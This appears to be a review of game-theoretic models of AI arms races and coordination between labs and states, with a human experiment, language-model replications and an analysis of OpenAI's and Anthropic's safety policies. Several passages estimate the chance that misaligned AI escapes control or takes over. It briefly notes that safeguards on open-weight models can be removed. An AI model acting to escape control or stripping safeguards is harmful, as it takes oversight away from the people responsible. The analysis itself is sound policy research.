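Both results have exceptions, though the paper's summary doesn't mention any for the result about information. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 1, the chance of disaster is 56% if each team knows only its own capability but 42% if every team knows all the teams' capabilities. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when capability matters much more than precautions and each team knows only its own capability. If *μ* is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%. Only teams with low capability take risks in that case, and the most capable of five teams seldom has low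 capability.

Later work makes the case against openness look even weaker. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, cite a 2022 model by Emery-Xu and others in which revealing capabilities usually reduces the risk, except in a fiercely competitive race where cutting corners almost guarantees victory. Armstrong and colleagues themselves note that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other and reach agreements. Their result is therefore a poor argument for hiding progress in general, but it explains why a close race that everyone can see may be dangerous.

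### Cheaper computing power

In Armstrong's model, each team's capability is given from the start. In Jensen and colleagues' model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of the total performance, so the strongest developer is the most likely winner but is not certain to win.

Performance *p* grows with the computing power *X*ₚ that a developer spends on it, and safety *s* grows with the computing power *X*ₛ spent on safety:

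*p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^*β*

*s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^*α* / *p*^*θ*

*A* and *B* are constants. The exponents *α* and *β* measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing power. The exponent *θ* is the strength of the safety-performance trade-off, or how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. The variable *s* is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so *s* = 4 means odds of four to one, or an 80% chance of avoiding one.

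Suppose computing power becomes cheaper and a developer doubles both kinds of spending. Performance rises by a factor of 2^*β*, and the odds of safety change by a factor of 2^(*α* − *θβ*). The developer becomes safer if *α* is greater than *θβ*. For example, suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and the developer starts with an 80% chance of avoiding disaster. Doubling raises that chance to 83% if *θ* is 0.5, leaves it unchanged if *θ* is 1 and lowers it to 77% if *θ* is 1.5.

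When *θ* is 1, cheaper computing power helps safety only if safety scales faster with computing power than performance does. The stronger the trade-off, the stricter this requirement. Jensen and colleagues found the same condition when they calculated the best strategies for identical competitors, who could respond to lower prices by shifting more of their spending to safety. They solved the model numerically, so this is a pattern across the cases they tried, not a proof. They also point out that researchers know far less about how safety scales with computing power than about how performance does, so it is unclear whether falling prices help safety.

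A large enough subsidy to one developer makes the risk of disaster arbitrarily low, because the developer gets far enough ahead to spend heavily on safety. A small subsidy can do harm by drawing the developers closer together. Even helping the more safety-conscious of two developers can backfire unless it is much more safety-conscious than its rival. As in Armstrong's model, a large lead lets the leader be careful, but it also means that a single developer controls the result.

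### A formula that leaves rivalry out

A more recent formula turns out to work differently from how its creators describe it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, treat the AI arms race between two states as a prisoner's dilemma. Each state's security is

*U* = own capability − *ψ* × rival's capability,

where *ψ* (psi) is the strength of the rivalry. Work on alignment slows the growth of capability. Catalini and colleagues argue that a state which pauses for safety falls behind, so competition forces every state to reduce alignment to the minimum.

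For example, suppose a state reaches a capability of 10 if it neglects safety and 8 if it is careful. If its rival is careful, the state gets 10 − 8*ψ* by neglecting safety and 8 − 8*ψ* by being careful. If its rival neglects safety, the state gets 10 − 10*ψ* and 8 − 10*ψ* respectively. In both cases, the state gets 2 more by neglecting safety, whatever the value of *ψ*.

| Rivalry (*ψ*) | Gain from neglecting safety, whatever the rival does | Each state's gain if both neglect safety |
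|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2 | +2 |
| 0.5 | +2 | +1 |
| 1 | +2 | 0 |
| 2 | +2 | −2 |

A state with no rivalry would neglect safety just as readily, because the formula contains no cost for a badly aligned system and safety only slows the state down. As rivalry (*ψ*) rises, the states gain less from both neglecting safety, but neither races any harder. Mutual neglect leaves both better off until *ψ* exceeds 1, when it leaves both worse off and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

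Adding a cost for accidents isn't enough to fix this. If neglecting safety costs the state 1 in expected harm, the gain falls from 2 to 1 for every value of *ψ*. Rivalry affects a state's choice only if the state also values being ahead:

*U* = own capability + *ψ* × (own capability − rival's capability) − expected harm

If the expected harm from neglecting safety is 3, a state that neglects it gains 2 + 2*ψ* − 3, so it does so only when *ψ* is above 0.5. If both states neglect safety, neither gets ahead, and each ends up 1 worse off than if both had been careful. In this version, rivalry does create a prisoner's dilemma. This version is also closer to what Catalini and colleagues write, which is that states value relative capability over absolute safety. Their conclusion may therefore be right even though their formula doesn't support it.

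Neither version lets one side's choice affect the other's best reply. In Bono's contest between attackers and defenders, it does.

### An AI race in the laboratory

These models do not establish whether people behave as predicted. In 2020 The Anh Han and three co-authors published an evolutionary model of an AI race, in which developers copy the strategies that earn the most instead of working out the best one. Bova and colleagues summarise this line of work as showing that developers often ignore safety norms unless a government gives them a reason not to.

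In each round, the developers share a benefit of 4 in proportion to their speed. A careful developer moves at speed 1 and loses 1 to precautions, while a careless one moves at speed 1.5 and loses nothing. Two careful developers earn 4/2 − 1 = 1 each, but five earn 4/5 − 1 = −0.2 each, because their shares are smaller and precautions still take 1 from each. Five careless developers earn 4/5 = 0.8 each.

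Han later turned the two-player version into an experiment with Elias Fernández Domingos, and they reported the results in July 2026 in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online, paired them at random and asked each to act for a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player earned 0.6.

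The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. Only the winner then risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

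These rules strongly reward being slightly faster than the other player. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always choose Safe get 59 units each. If one of them instead chooses Unsafe once, that player wins outright and gets 110.4 units, barring a setback. Even in the 90% group, one Unsafe move in nine carries a 10% risk of a setback, so the player can still expect about 99 units. But if both players in that group always choose Unsafe, each can expect about 7.

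The researchers publicly registered two hypotheses before collecting data. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected players who were generally more willing to take risks, as measured by a choice of gambles, to choose Unsafe more often. The data supported neither hypothesis.

The table covers the 338 participants in the main regressions, from the second round onwards. The predictions come from *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which reconstructed the evolutionary model that Fernández Domingos and Han compared with their data.

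| Maximum risk | Participants | From South Africa | Unsafe choices | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 69% | 64.0% | 99.2% |
| 60% | 105 | 23% | 55.8% | 98.0% |
| 90% | 136 | 43% | 56.4% | 1.9% |

The evolutionary model predicts that Unsafe play collapses between the 60% and 90% groups, but people in those two groups played almost identically. Fernández Domingos and Han get a better fit by assuming that players barely respond to payoffs. In their best-fitting setting, a player has only a 52.5% chance of copying the better of two strategies whose payoffs differ by 10 units. If payoffs had no influence, the model would settle at about 50% Unsafe play, which is close to what people did. The fit is therefore weak evidence that people follow the strategies in the model.

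Players did choose Unsafe more often in the 10% group, but this comparison is less reliable than it looks. The researchers added that group after seeing the first results, collected its data later and ended up with a different mix of nationalities. In the main regressions, which take nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk into account, the differences between the groups are not statistically significant. (One figure caption states that Unsafe play was higher in the 60% and 90% groups, but the paper's own summary statistics show the opposite.)

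### The rival's last move and falling behind

After the registered hypotheses failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions. Such exploratory results need more caution, because anyone who tries enough comparisons will find some that look significant by chance.

The clearest pattern was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In a regression without interaction terms, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 2.3, which would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 70%.

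The association is weaker in the type of regression the researchers had registered, which allows for some pairs being more prone to Unsafe play throughout. When a player's own last move was Safe, a rival's Unsafe move multiplies the odds of playing Unsafe by 1.8 in the fullest of the main regressions but by 1.3 in the registered one, where the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. Some of the apparent response may therefore come from chance pairings of two risk-takers. But the players in a pair also influence each other from the first round, which would make the whole pair look more reckless, so the registered regression may understate the response.

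The paper's title refers to a less certain result. In the fullest regression, after both players had chosen Safe, being one step further behind multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.3. This effect is barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant when the regression leaves out the player's first move (*p* = 0.113) or in the registered regression (*p* = 0.064). After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimate is reversed, with players who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

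The data might hide a real effect of falling behind. Players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so the leaders include many people who like to take risks, and they may keep taking them for reasons unrelated to their position. This would make leaders look reckless even if falling behind does push people towards Unsafe moves. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving randomly chosen players a head start. It is plausible that falling behind drives unsafe development, but the experiment only suggests this and doesn't establish it.

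The experiment also does not show that competition itself made people less careful. Every participant had a rival and the same prize for winning, so there was no group without competition to compare them with.

### The same race with language models

Pham and colleagues had language models play the race against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for three versions of Gemini Flash. These rates don't follow model size, since the small GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe less often than the much larger Claude Opus 5, while the small Gemini models chose it most often.

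Similar averages can also hide different behaviour. GPT-5.4-nano matched people closely on average, but it responded much less to its rival's last move. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. This pattern is much closer to the evolutionary model's prediction than people's choices were. However, the evolutionary model also predicts nearly constant Unsafe play at a maximum risk of 60%, and Opus's average of 33% is too low for that.

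A model can also choose a legal move without understanding the game. The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs 17% of the time. The seven models compared with people did not take this test and may well have done better, but their choices are hard to interpret without those results.

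Small changes to the instructions also mattered. Qwen's rate of Unsafe play rose from 52% to 61% when it was given a card with the arithmetic already done, although the margins of error overlap. Changing the description of the company's executive from very cautious to very willing to take risks raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured willingness to take risks had almost no relation to how they played. Because one sentence in the instructions can matter as much as the choice of model, an organisation that lets an AI agent make competitive decisions should test the exact instructions it will use.

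Adding competitors had no consistent effect. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Each combination of model, risk level and group size had only ten races, and the payoffs also changed with the number of players.

With no description of the executive, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%), as the falling-behind account predicts. With a description that encouraged risk, it instead took more risks when it was leading (63%) than when it was last (50%). Pham and colleagues suspect that this result has the same problem as the human data, which is that players who frequently choose Unsafe end up in the lead because of it.

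### Applying the models to organisations that deploy AI

These arms-race models describe how much safety a competitor gives up for speed. For an organisation that deploys AI, the closest equivalent to this trade-off is how long it tests a new model before using it. None of the arms-race models includes the size of an AI model, so they can't predict whether rivalry will lead a bank to choose a large model or a small one.

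Armstrong's result applies fairly well when one side's success ruins the other. Armies at war have high enmity, and if both can get equally good AI models soon after release, neither has much of a lead, so the formula predicts very little testing. Two hospitals have almost no enmity, since neither suffers much when the other treats its patients well, so in his model even a tiny lead is enough for complete safety. If hospitals still skip tests, as many of those that adopted DeepSeek may have done, the reason is probably something outside his model, such as prestige or a lack of staff who know how to test.

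Other assumptions fit deployment less well. Armstrong's race has one winner, but a hospital that adopts a model six months late can still use it. A disaster in his model wipes out everyone's gains, whereas a wrong diagnosis mainly harms one patient. A deployer that discovers a fault can usually go back to its old model, but a developer can't undo a catastrophe. Competitors that meet repeatedly can also respond to each other's restraint, which isn't possible in a single race.

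The laboratory race is closer to deployment in one respect, because the player who takes the risk bears the loss, as a bank does when its own untested model loses money. But the prize was 100 units, while a round paid at most 2.4, and few deployers gain that much by being slightly ahead. Fast trading is an exception, since the first order to arrive takes the whole profit.

The tendency to copy a rival's last move may be the most useful result for deployers, if it holds up. It would fit Chinese hospitals' rapid adoption of DeepSeek, though imitation is only one possible explanation. Participants also chose between options labelled "Safe" and "Unsafe", while a hospital manager choosing between a famous new model and an older one has no such labels.

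A condition like Jensen's applies to inference compute. If running a model becomes cheaper, a hospital can spend the savings on a second run to check each answer, or it can give the model longer and riskier tasks. Cheaper computing makes the hospital safer only if the checks improve faster than the new tasks add risk. The trade-off may be weaker for deployers than for developers, and Jensen and colleagues note that it can disappear where customers insist on safety, as they probably would with self-driving cars.

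Catalini and colleagues also model firms that deploy AI agents, but their model has no term for rivals, and liability is the main influence on how much a firm spends checking its agents' work. A firm spends more if it has to pay for more of the harm its agents cause or if it runs more of them. It still spends less than would be best for society, because its checks produce tools and knowledge that other firms can use for free. If that is right, a regulator could get deployers to test more by making them pay for the damage, without having to persuade them that their rivals will slow down.

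## Models of coordination between rivals

Rivals may hold back even without liability if any one of them could cause a disaster that ruins them all. Several recent models show when that shared danger is enough to restrain them. These models describe developers or states building AI, not organisations choosing what to deploy.

### Two firms and a safety line

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance their capability, from a standstill to full speed. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction of full speed. There is no risk of disaster unless at least one firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, in which case a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can happen at any time.

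Suppose, with invented numbers, that at full speed a firm's own progress raises its profit by 20% a year and its rival's lowers it by 10%. Safety knowledge advances at half of full speed, and the danger is the same at any distance above the safety line. Profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race and by 5% if both pace, meaning that they stay level with the line. Racing adds 5 points of growth, so both firms do better by pacing if the danger above the line is more than 5% a year.

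A leader whose rival races regardless has less to gain from pacing. When it paces, its own progress adds 10% a year instead of 20%, while the rival's progress still subtracts 10%. Pacing alone lowers its growth by 10 points, so it is worthwhile only if the danger is above 10% a year. Even then, the leader avoids the danger only until the rival catches up.

| Danger above the line | Best reply to a rival that would also pace | Leader's best reply to a rival that always races | Stable outcomes |
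|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% a year | race | race | racing |
| 5–10% a year | pace | race | racing and pacing |
| Over 10% a year | pace | pace | pacing |

An outcome is stable if neither firm gains by departing from it alone. In the middle row, the game is a stag hunt, and which outcome the firms reach depends on what each expects the other to do. In the top row, the firms face no dilemma, because both earn more by racing. People outside the firms may still want them to slow down, since a disaster appears in the model only as lost profit.

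Firms that start at the same point on the safety line don't face a prisoner's dilemma here, because they can observe and respond to each other instead of choosing only once. Each can pace for as long as the other does and race forever if the other speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh show that this strategy can sustain pacing whenever both firms earn more by pacing than by racing, unless the danger is so high that the threat to race isn't credible.

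Pacing is also easier to sustain when safety knowledge advances faster or firms are more patient. But it may fail if the firms are already far above the line. Waiting for safety to catch up would then mean a long period of danger and lost growth, so the leader may prefer to keep racing.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so a firm may find out late that its rival has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between developing a model and deploying it. A firm that secretly speeds up builds a lead during the delay and keeps it even after the rival responds. The table applies their formula to the same invented firms, with a high discount rate of 30% a year.

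| Danger above the line | Longest delay at which pacing is stable |
|---|---|
| 4% a year | none |
| 6% | about 10 months |
| 7.5% | 2.7 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | any |

Secrecy therefore matters most when the danger is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that having an outside evaluator such as METR work inside each company could shorten the delay.

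Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study a harder case in which stopping is permanent. The danger comes only from advancing the technology, so it ends once both firms stop. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes past the point where it would stop even if it believed its rival had already stopped. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and have no reason to continue.

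If the news travels slowly, the firm that stops first loses ground and remains exposed to the danger until its rival finds out. When the delay is too long, racing until disaster becomes a stable outcome, though stopping together may also be stable.

Faster news that a rival has stopped can also make things worse if the firms don't trust each other. In one of the paper's examples, each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival is rational, and that otherwise it will never stop. If the paper's unit of time is a year, two rational firms can still both stop at the outset when news takes three years on average. When it takes one year, every stable outcome is a race to disaster, because each firm would rather keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. When it takes six months, rational firms no longer necessarily race forever, because a firm that stops first can expect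 a rational rival to follow soon.

Partial transparency may therefore be worse than either very little or a lot. This result depends on extreme distrust and a very dangerous technology, so it is a poor reason to reject monitoring in general. It suggests that a monitoring scheme should include an agreed date for stopping, so that firms don't wait for each other.

The claim that more danger favours restraint also has an exception. If the danger persists after both firms stop, uniformly higher danger makes the race longer, because a firm that already expects to lose everything has little to protect by stopping.

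### Three labs, one prize and a shared hazard

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three AI companies numerically. The numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. The main ones come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumed or fitted the rest.

The dangerous period starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab starts by spending 50% of its computing power on making models more capable, 5% on safety research and the rest on serving customers. With that split, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in a catastrophe that wipes out all three labs.

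A lab that slows down has more time to build up safety knowledge, which reduces the danger at every later stage, but it also spends more months with dangerous systems in use. Gan defines the "value of a month" as the net reduction in hazard from one more month of delay. At the racing pace this value is 8.3%, so delaying all three labs by a month would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

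When a common rule sets every lab's research share, the only cost of another month's delay is that the labs' profits arrive later. At Gan's discount rate, each month of delay reduces the present value of those profits by 0.25%. The labs therefore slow down until the benefit of another month falls to 0.25%.

A lab that slows down alone reduces only the third of the hazard that comes from its own research, so a month's delay is worth a third of 8.3%, or about 2.75%. The lab loses 0.25% from waiting and another 2.5% from its lower chance of winning commercial leadership, which makes up half the industry's value. The gain and the loss are equal, so the lab has no net incentive to slow down and keeps racing.

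The contest for the prize and the hazard externality drive this race. The externality is that each lab ignores the part of the shared hazard that its own speed imposes on the other labs. Gan separates the two forces by removing one at a time. The duration in the second row of the table is calculated from his formula.

| Forces at work | Labs slow until a month is worth | Research share | Duration | Chance of catastrophe |
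|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 5.8%, a drop of 69 percentage points. If the contest is removed first, the chance falls to 12%, so removing the contest accounts for 63 of those points, or 91% of the drop. If the hazard externality is removed first, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39% of the drop.

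The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard it creates will accept three times as much hazard for the same improvement in its odds of winning. The contest accounts for 65% when averaged over both orders, so the 91% figure shouldn't be read as its overall share.

Even the 65% depends on an assumption that racing labs use exactly 50% of their computing power for capability research. Gan chose the strength of the contest to produce that share. The model shows how strong a contest would have to be to explain it, but not whether the real contest is that strong.

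A research share of 0.06% is almost a halt at first. But computing power doubles every six months in the model, so by month 69 that share is about three and a half times the computing power the racing labs spent on research at the start. If a common rule could delay the labs by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 47%.

The chance of catastrophe in a race also rises with the number of labs. It is 53% with two labs instead of three, and 81% with four. Each additional lab gives the others another rival to take the prize from and reduces the share of the hazard that each lab takes into account.

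### One lab's restraint, open publication and the Accord

If one lab alone cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, because they are still competing with each other. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this drop is about 27% of the one a common rule would achieve. A voluntary pledge by all three labs to adopt the 0.06% share wouldn't last, since each would gain by raising its share again.

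Publication could slow the labs without a rule. If every lab immediately published all its findings about capability, no lab could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would also advance all three labs together, so each lab would face the full hazard that its work created. Gan shows that the labs would then choose the same overall pace as under a common rule.

Releasing an open-weight model discloses much less than this, because the developer can keep its methods and its next model private. If labs publish late, each has a head start until it publishes, which restores some of the competition. Gan's model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the published findings.

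Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety controls and audits. The Accord sets no limit on speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race. It could still reduce the danger if it got labs to do more safety research. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. The drop would be larger if the labs didn't respond to the lower danger by raising their capability research from 50% to 75%. Adding a common rule to the higher safety share would cut the chance to 4.1%.

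This is a useful warning about safety measures that leave the reasons for racing in place, but a weak prediction about the Accord. The model doesn't cover how well the audits work. An audit that uncovers a dangerous fault might stop a release, which is a different effect from doing more research. The model also leaves out the revenue labs earn from customers along the way, which might give them a reason to move computing power away from research.

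### Two states and a moratorium

Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, is self-defeating if the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. That advantage is a common argument for racing, but it would give a state that is falling behind a strong reason to attack before its rival succeeds. A race also raises the risk that the winner loses control of the system, or that its power undermines liberal democracy at home. States that care most about survival should therefore prefer mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, and that cooperation is achievable.

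The conclusion depends on both the dangers and what a lone defector could gain. In the two-agency example, the same dangers produced a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depending on that gain. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how bad a catastrophe would have to be for restraint to become the best response.

In one model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state that wins after racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, which is a catastrophe for both states, while a state that wins after pausing has no such risk. Winning safely is worth 1, and in the harshest version losing is worth 0. A catastrophe is worth −*C*, where *C* can be greater than 1.

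Take two equally strong states. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning, worth 0.5. In one of the paper's settings, a state that races against a pausing rival wins 82% of the time, so its expected payoff is

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*)

This is below 0.5 when *C* is above about 1.6, so a state that trusts its rival to pause should then pause too. If it expects its rival to race, it should pause only when *C* is above about 8.9. Between those values, the two states are in a trust dilemma. If catastrophe means extinction, a government might well put *C* above 8.9, and it should then pause whatever its rival does.

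Unequal positions change the problem. The table, calculated from the paper's formulas with the same settings, gives the values of *C* for each outcome.

| Frontrunner's chance if both make the same choice | Only a mutual race is stable | Only the laggard races | Race and pause are both stable | Only a mutual pause is stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 1.6 | – | 1.6–8.9 | above 8.9 |
| 73% | below 2.8 | – | 2.8–4.3 | above 4.3 |
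| 88% | below 1.4 | 1.4–3.6 | – | above 3.6 |

Rivals need to trust each other under the widest range of conditions when they are equal. With a moderate gap, the laggard has more to gain from racing, so it will join a pause only if the potential catastrophe is worse. With a large gap, the frontrunner has enough of a lead to pause alone, but the laggard may then overtake it. An agreement between unequal states might therefore have to offer the laggard something, such as a share of the benefits. In the model, this would make losing safely worth more, which lowers the thresholds for joining a pause.

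The word "pause" makes the model look more favourable to a moratorium than it is. In the model, when both states pause, one of them still wins and its system is perfectly safe, which is closer to slow, careful development than to an open-ended ban. A real moratorium would postpone the benefits without guaranteeing a safe system at the end.

Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful. The open letters, opinion polls and international summits they cite show growing concern, but not how a government would weigh a catastrophe against losing to its rival. The paper is a preprint that no journal has reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

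States would also have to detect secret work. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to verify international agreements on AI, divides this into three tasks for inspectors: keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking new chips as they enter use, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. Undeclared chips alone could break an agreement if their combined computing power exceeded its limit.

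A long pause can make cheating more tempting. In Gan's model, a lab's capacity for research doubles every year even while it pauses, because its stock of computing power keeps growing. If it secretly restarted after two years, it could advance four times as fast as when it stopped. Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), finds that the monitoring two countries need may eventually cost one of them more than that country gains from cooperating. Voluntary restraint then ends unless the terms change. The agreement would last longer with cheaper monitoring, a faster response to violations, or a requirement that both countries do equal amounts of safety research.

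### Disagreement about the danger

All these models assume that both sides know the danger and agree on its size, which is probably the least realistic thing about them. Suppose one of the two firms on the safety line puts the danger at 4% a year and the other puts it at 7.5%. The optimistic firm will race whatever its rival does. The cautious firm would pace if its rival shared its estimate, but its best reply to a firm that always races is to race too. One optimistic firm can therefore start a race that the other wanted to avoid. Better monitoring wouldn't help, because the cautious firm already knows what its rival will do.

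Published estimates differ by far more than this. One safety researcher supports Gan's 75%, with an estimate that assumes almost no safety effort. Gan's lower case of 25% comes from forecasters who estimated the chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%. These figures measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to, but no one has a reliable way to choose between them.

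The model's results depend on the estimate. With an estimate of 25%, a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69, and the contest accounts for 44% of the gap on average. The best research share under the rule rises from 0.06% to 0.72%, so labs that agreed to have a common rule could still disagree by a factor of twelve about how strict it should be. With an estimate below about 12%, the model cannot reproduce the assumed racing pace at any strength of contest, because delay is worth so little that labs would go faster even without a prize.

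Organisations that deploy AI usually share less of the danger than these developers and states do. The coordination models fit them best when one failure harms them all, as when many banks run the same model or a fatal error at one hospital turns patients against medical AI. Hospitals also face the problem of hidden progress, since they can seldom see how long a competitor tested its system. Publishing test results would help, but a hospital that considers the danger trivial may still deploy without waiting for them.

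## Developers' promises to hold back, and what rivals do to them

The largest AI developers have safety policies that list in advance the abilities that would oblige them to add safeguards, delay a release or stop training. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies both include provisions about rivals. These policies cover building and releasing models, so they affect a hospital or an army only by changing which models it can choose from. Hospitals themselves seldom say in advance what would make them wait before using a new model.

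### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two danger thresholds in each of three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development, and OpenAI has to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

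The framework also says that OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires in a field if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system in that field without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must announce it publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

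Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when it came out, quoting a one-sentence version that omits the conditions. Those conditions matter a good deal, though the promise to stay more protective is weaker than it sounds. Suppose, hypothetically, that OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's safeguards on an equally capable model stop 40%. OpenAI could cut its own figure to 41% and still be more protective.

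The condition about overall risk would prevent that cut. If the two companies' safeguards fail independently, an attacker who tries both models gets through at least one of them 62% of the time before the cut and 84% after it. But if the rival's safeguards stop nothing, the attacker always succeeds, so OpenAI's cut adds no risk.

The clause therefore lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards the most when a rival has none. That rival could well be an open-weight model, since people who download one can often remove its safeguards. If the NCSC is right that such models will match GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, the clause may matter more that year than it has so far.

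If every developer kept to a clause like this, none could be the first to lower its safeguards below the others', and safeguards would stay where they were. Once a developer does lower them, the clause lets others follow. Rivals also affect OpenAI's ordinary reviews, because its safety group considers the existing risk from other companies' models when it judges whether a safeguard is good enough.

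In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. In August 2026, it announced that it was rewriting the framework, eleven days after saying it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra. The clause on rivals may change.

### Anthropic's conditional delay

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. The promise was less firm than many people assumed, because Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise it if rivals made no similar commitments. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the promise.

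Anthropic describes holding back as a collective action problem. Society cares about the total risk from all developers, and if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic concedes that this hasn't happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

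The argument is right only under certain conditions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two developers are equally likely to build the first very powerful system. The chance of disaster is 10% if the careful developer builds it first and 50% if the careless one does. If both race, the overall chance is 30%. If the careful developer drops out, the careless one is certain to win, and the chance rises to 50%.

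Now suppose that the careless developer is careless mainly because a rival is close behind, and that without one its risk would fall to 25%. The careful developer's pause then lowers the chance of disaster from 30% to 25%. Armstrong's race model works this way, since a leader with a big enough lead can take every precaution. In Gan's model, too, restraint by one lab of three reduces the risk, though he gives all the labs the same safety effort and so can't represent a careless lab taking over. A further problem is that any developer can believe it is the one with the 10% risk.

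In place of the old promise, Anthropic made three commitments that depend on competitors. The table sets them beside OpenAI's framework.

| Situation | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The company has a clear lead | Its usual requirements apply | Delays until it can make a strong safety case or loses its lead |
| All close competitors can show strong safety | Its usual requirements apply | Delays until its own safety matches theirs |
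| A competitor has a better safeguard at similar cost | Its usual requirements apply | Makes a significant effort to match it, not necessarily with a delay |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | May lower its own, under three conditions | No commitment to delay |

In the second row, Anthropic acts like a player in a stag hunt, holding back if its rivals do. But it wants strong evidence about every competitor that has such a model or soon will, so a single careless or secretive rival releases it from the commitment. The last row shows a gap in Anthropic's new commitments, which don't require it to wait when it is level with a careless rival. The arms-race models predict the deepest cuts in safety in that situation.

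The promises to delay also apply only to "highly capable" models, which for Anthropic means models that dramatically speed up AI research. In version 3.0, the working test was whether a model could compress two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one. A model that is dangerous only because it can break into computers wouldn't meet that test, although OpenAI's framework does have a cyber threshold.

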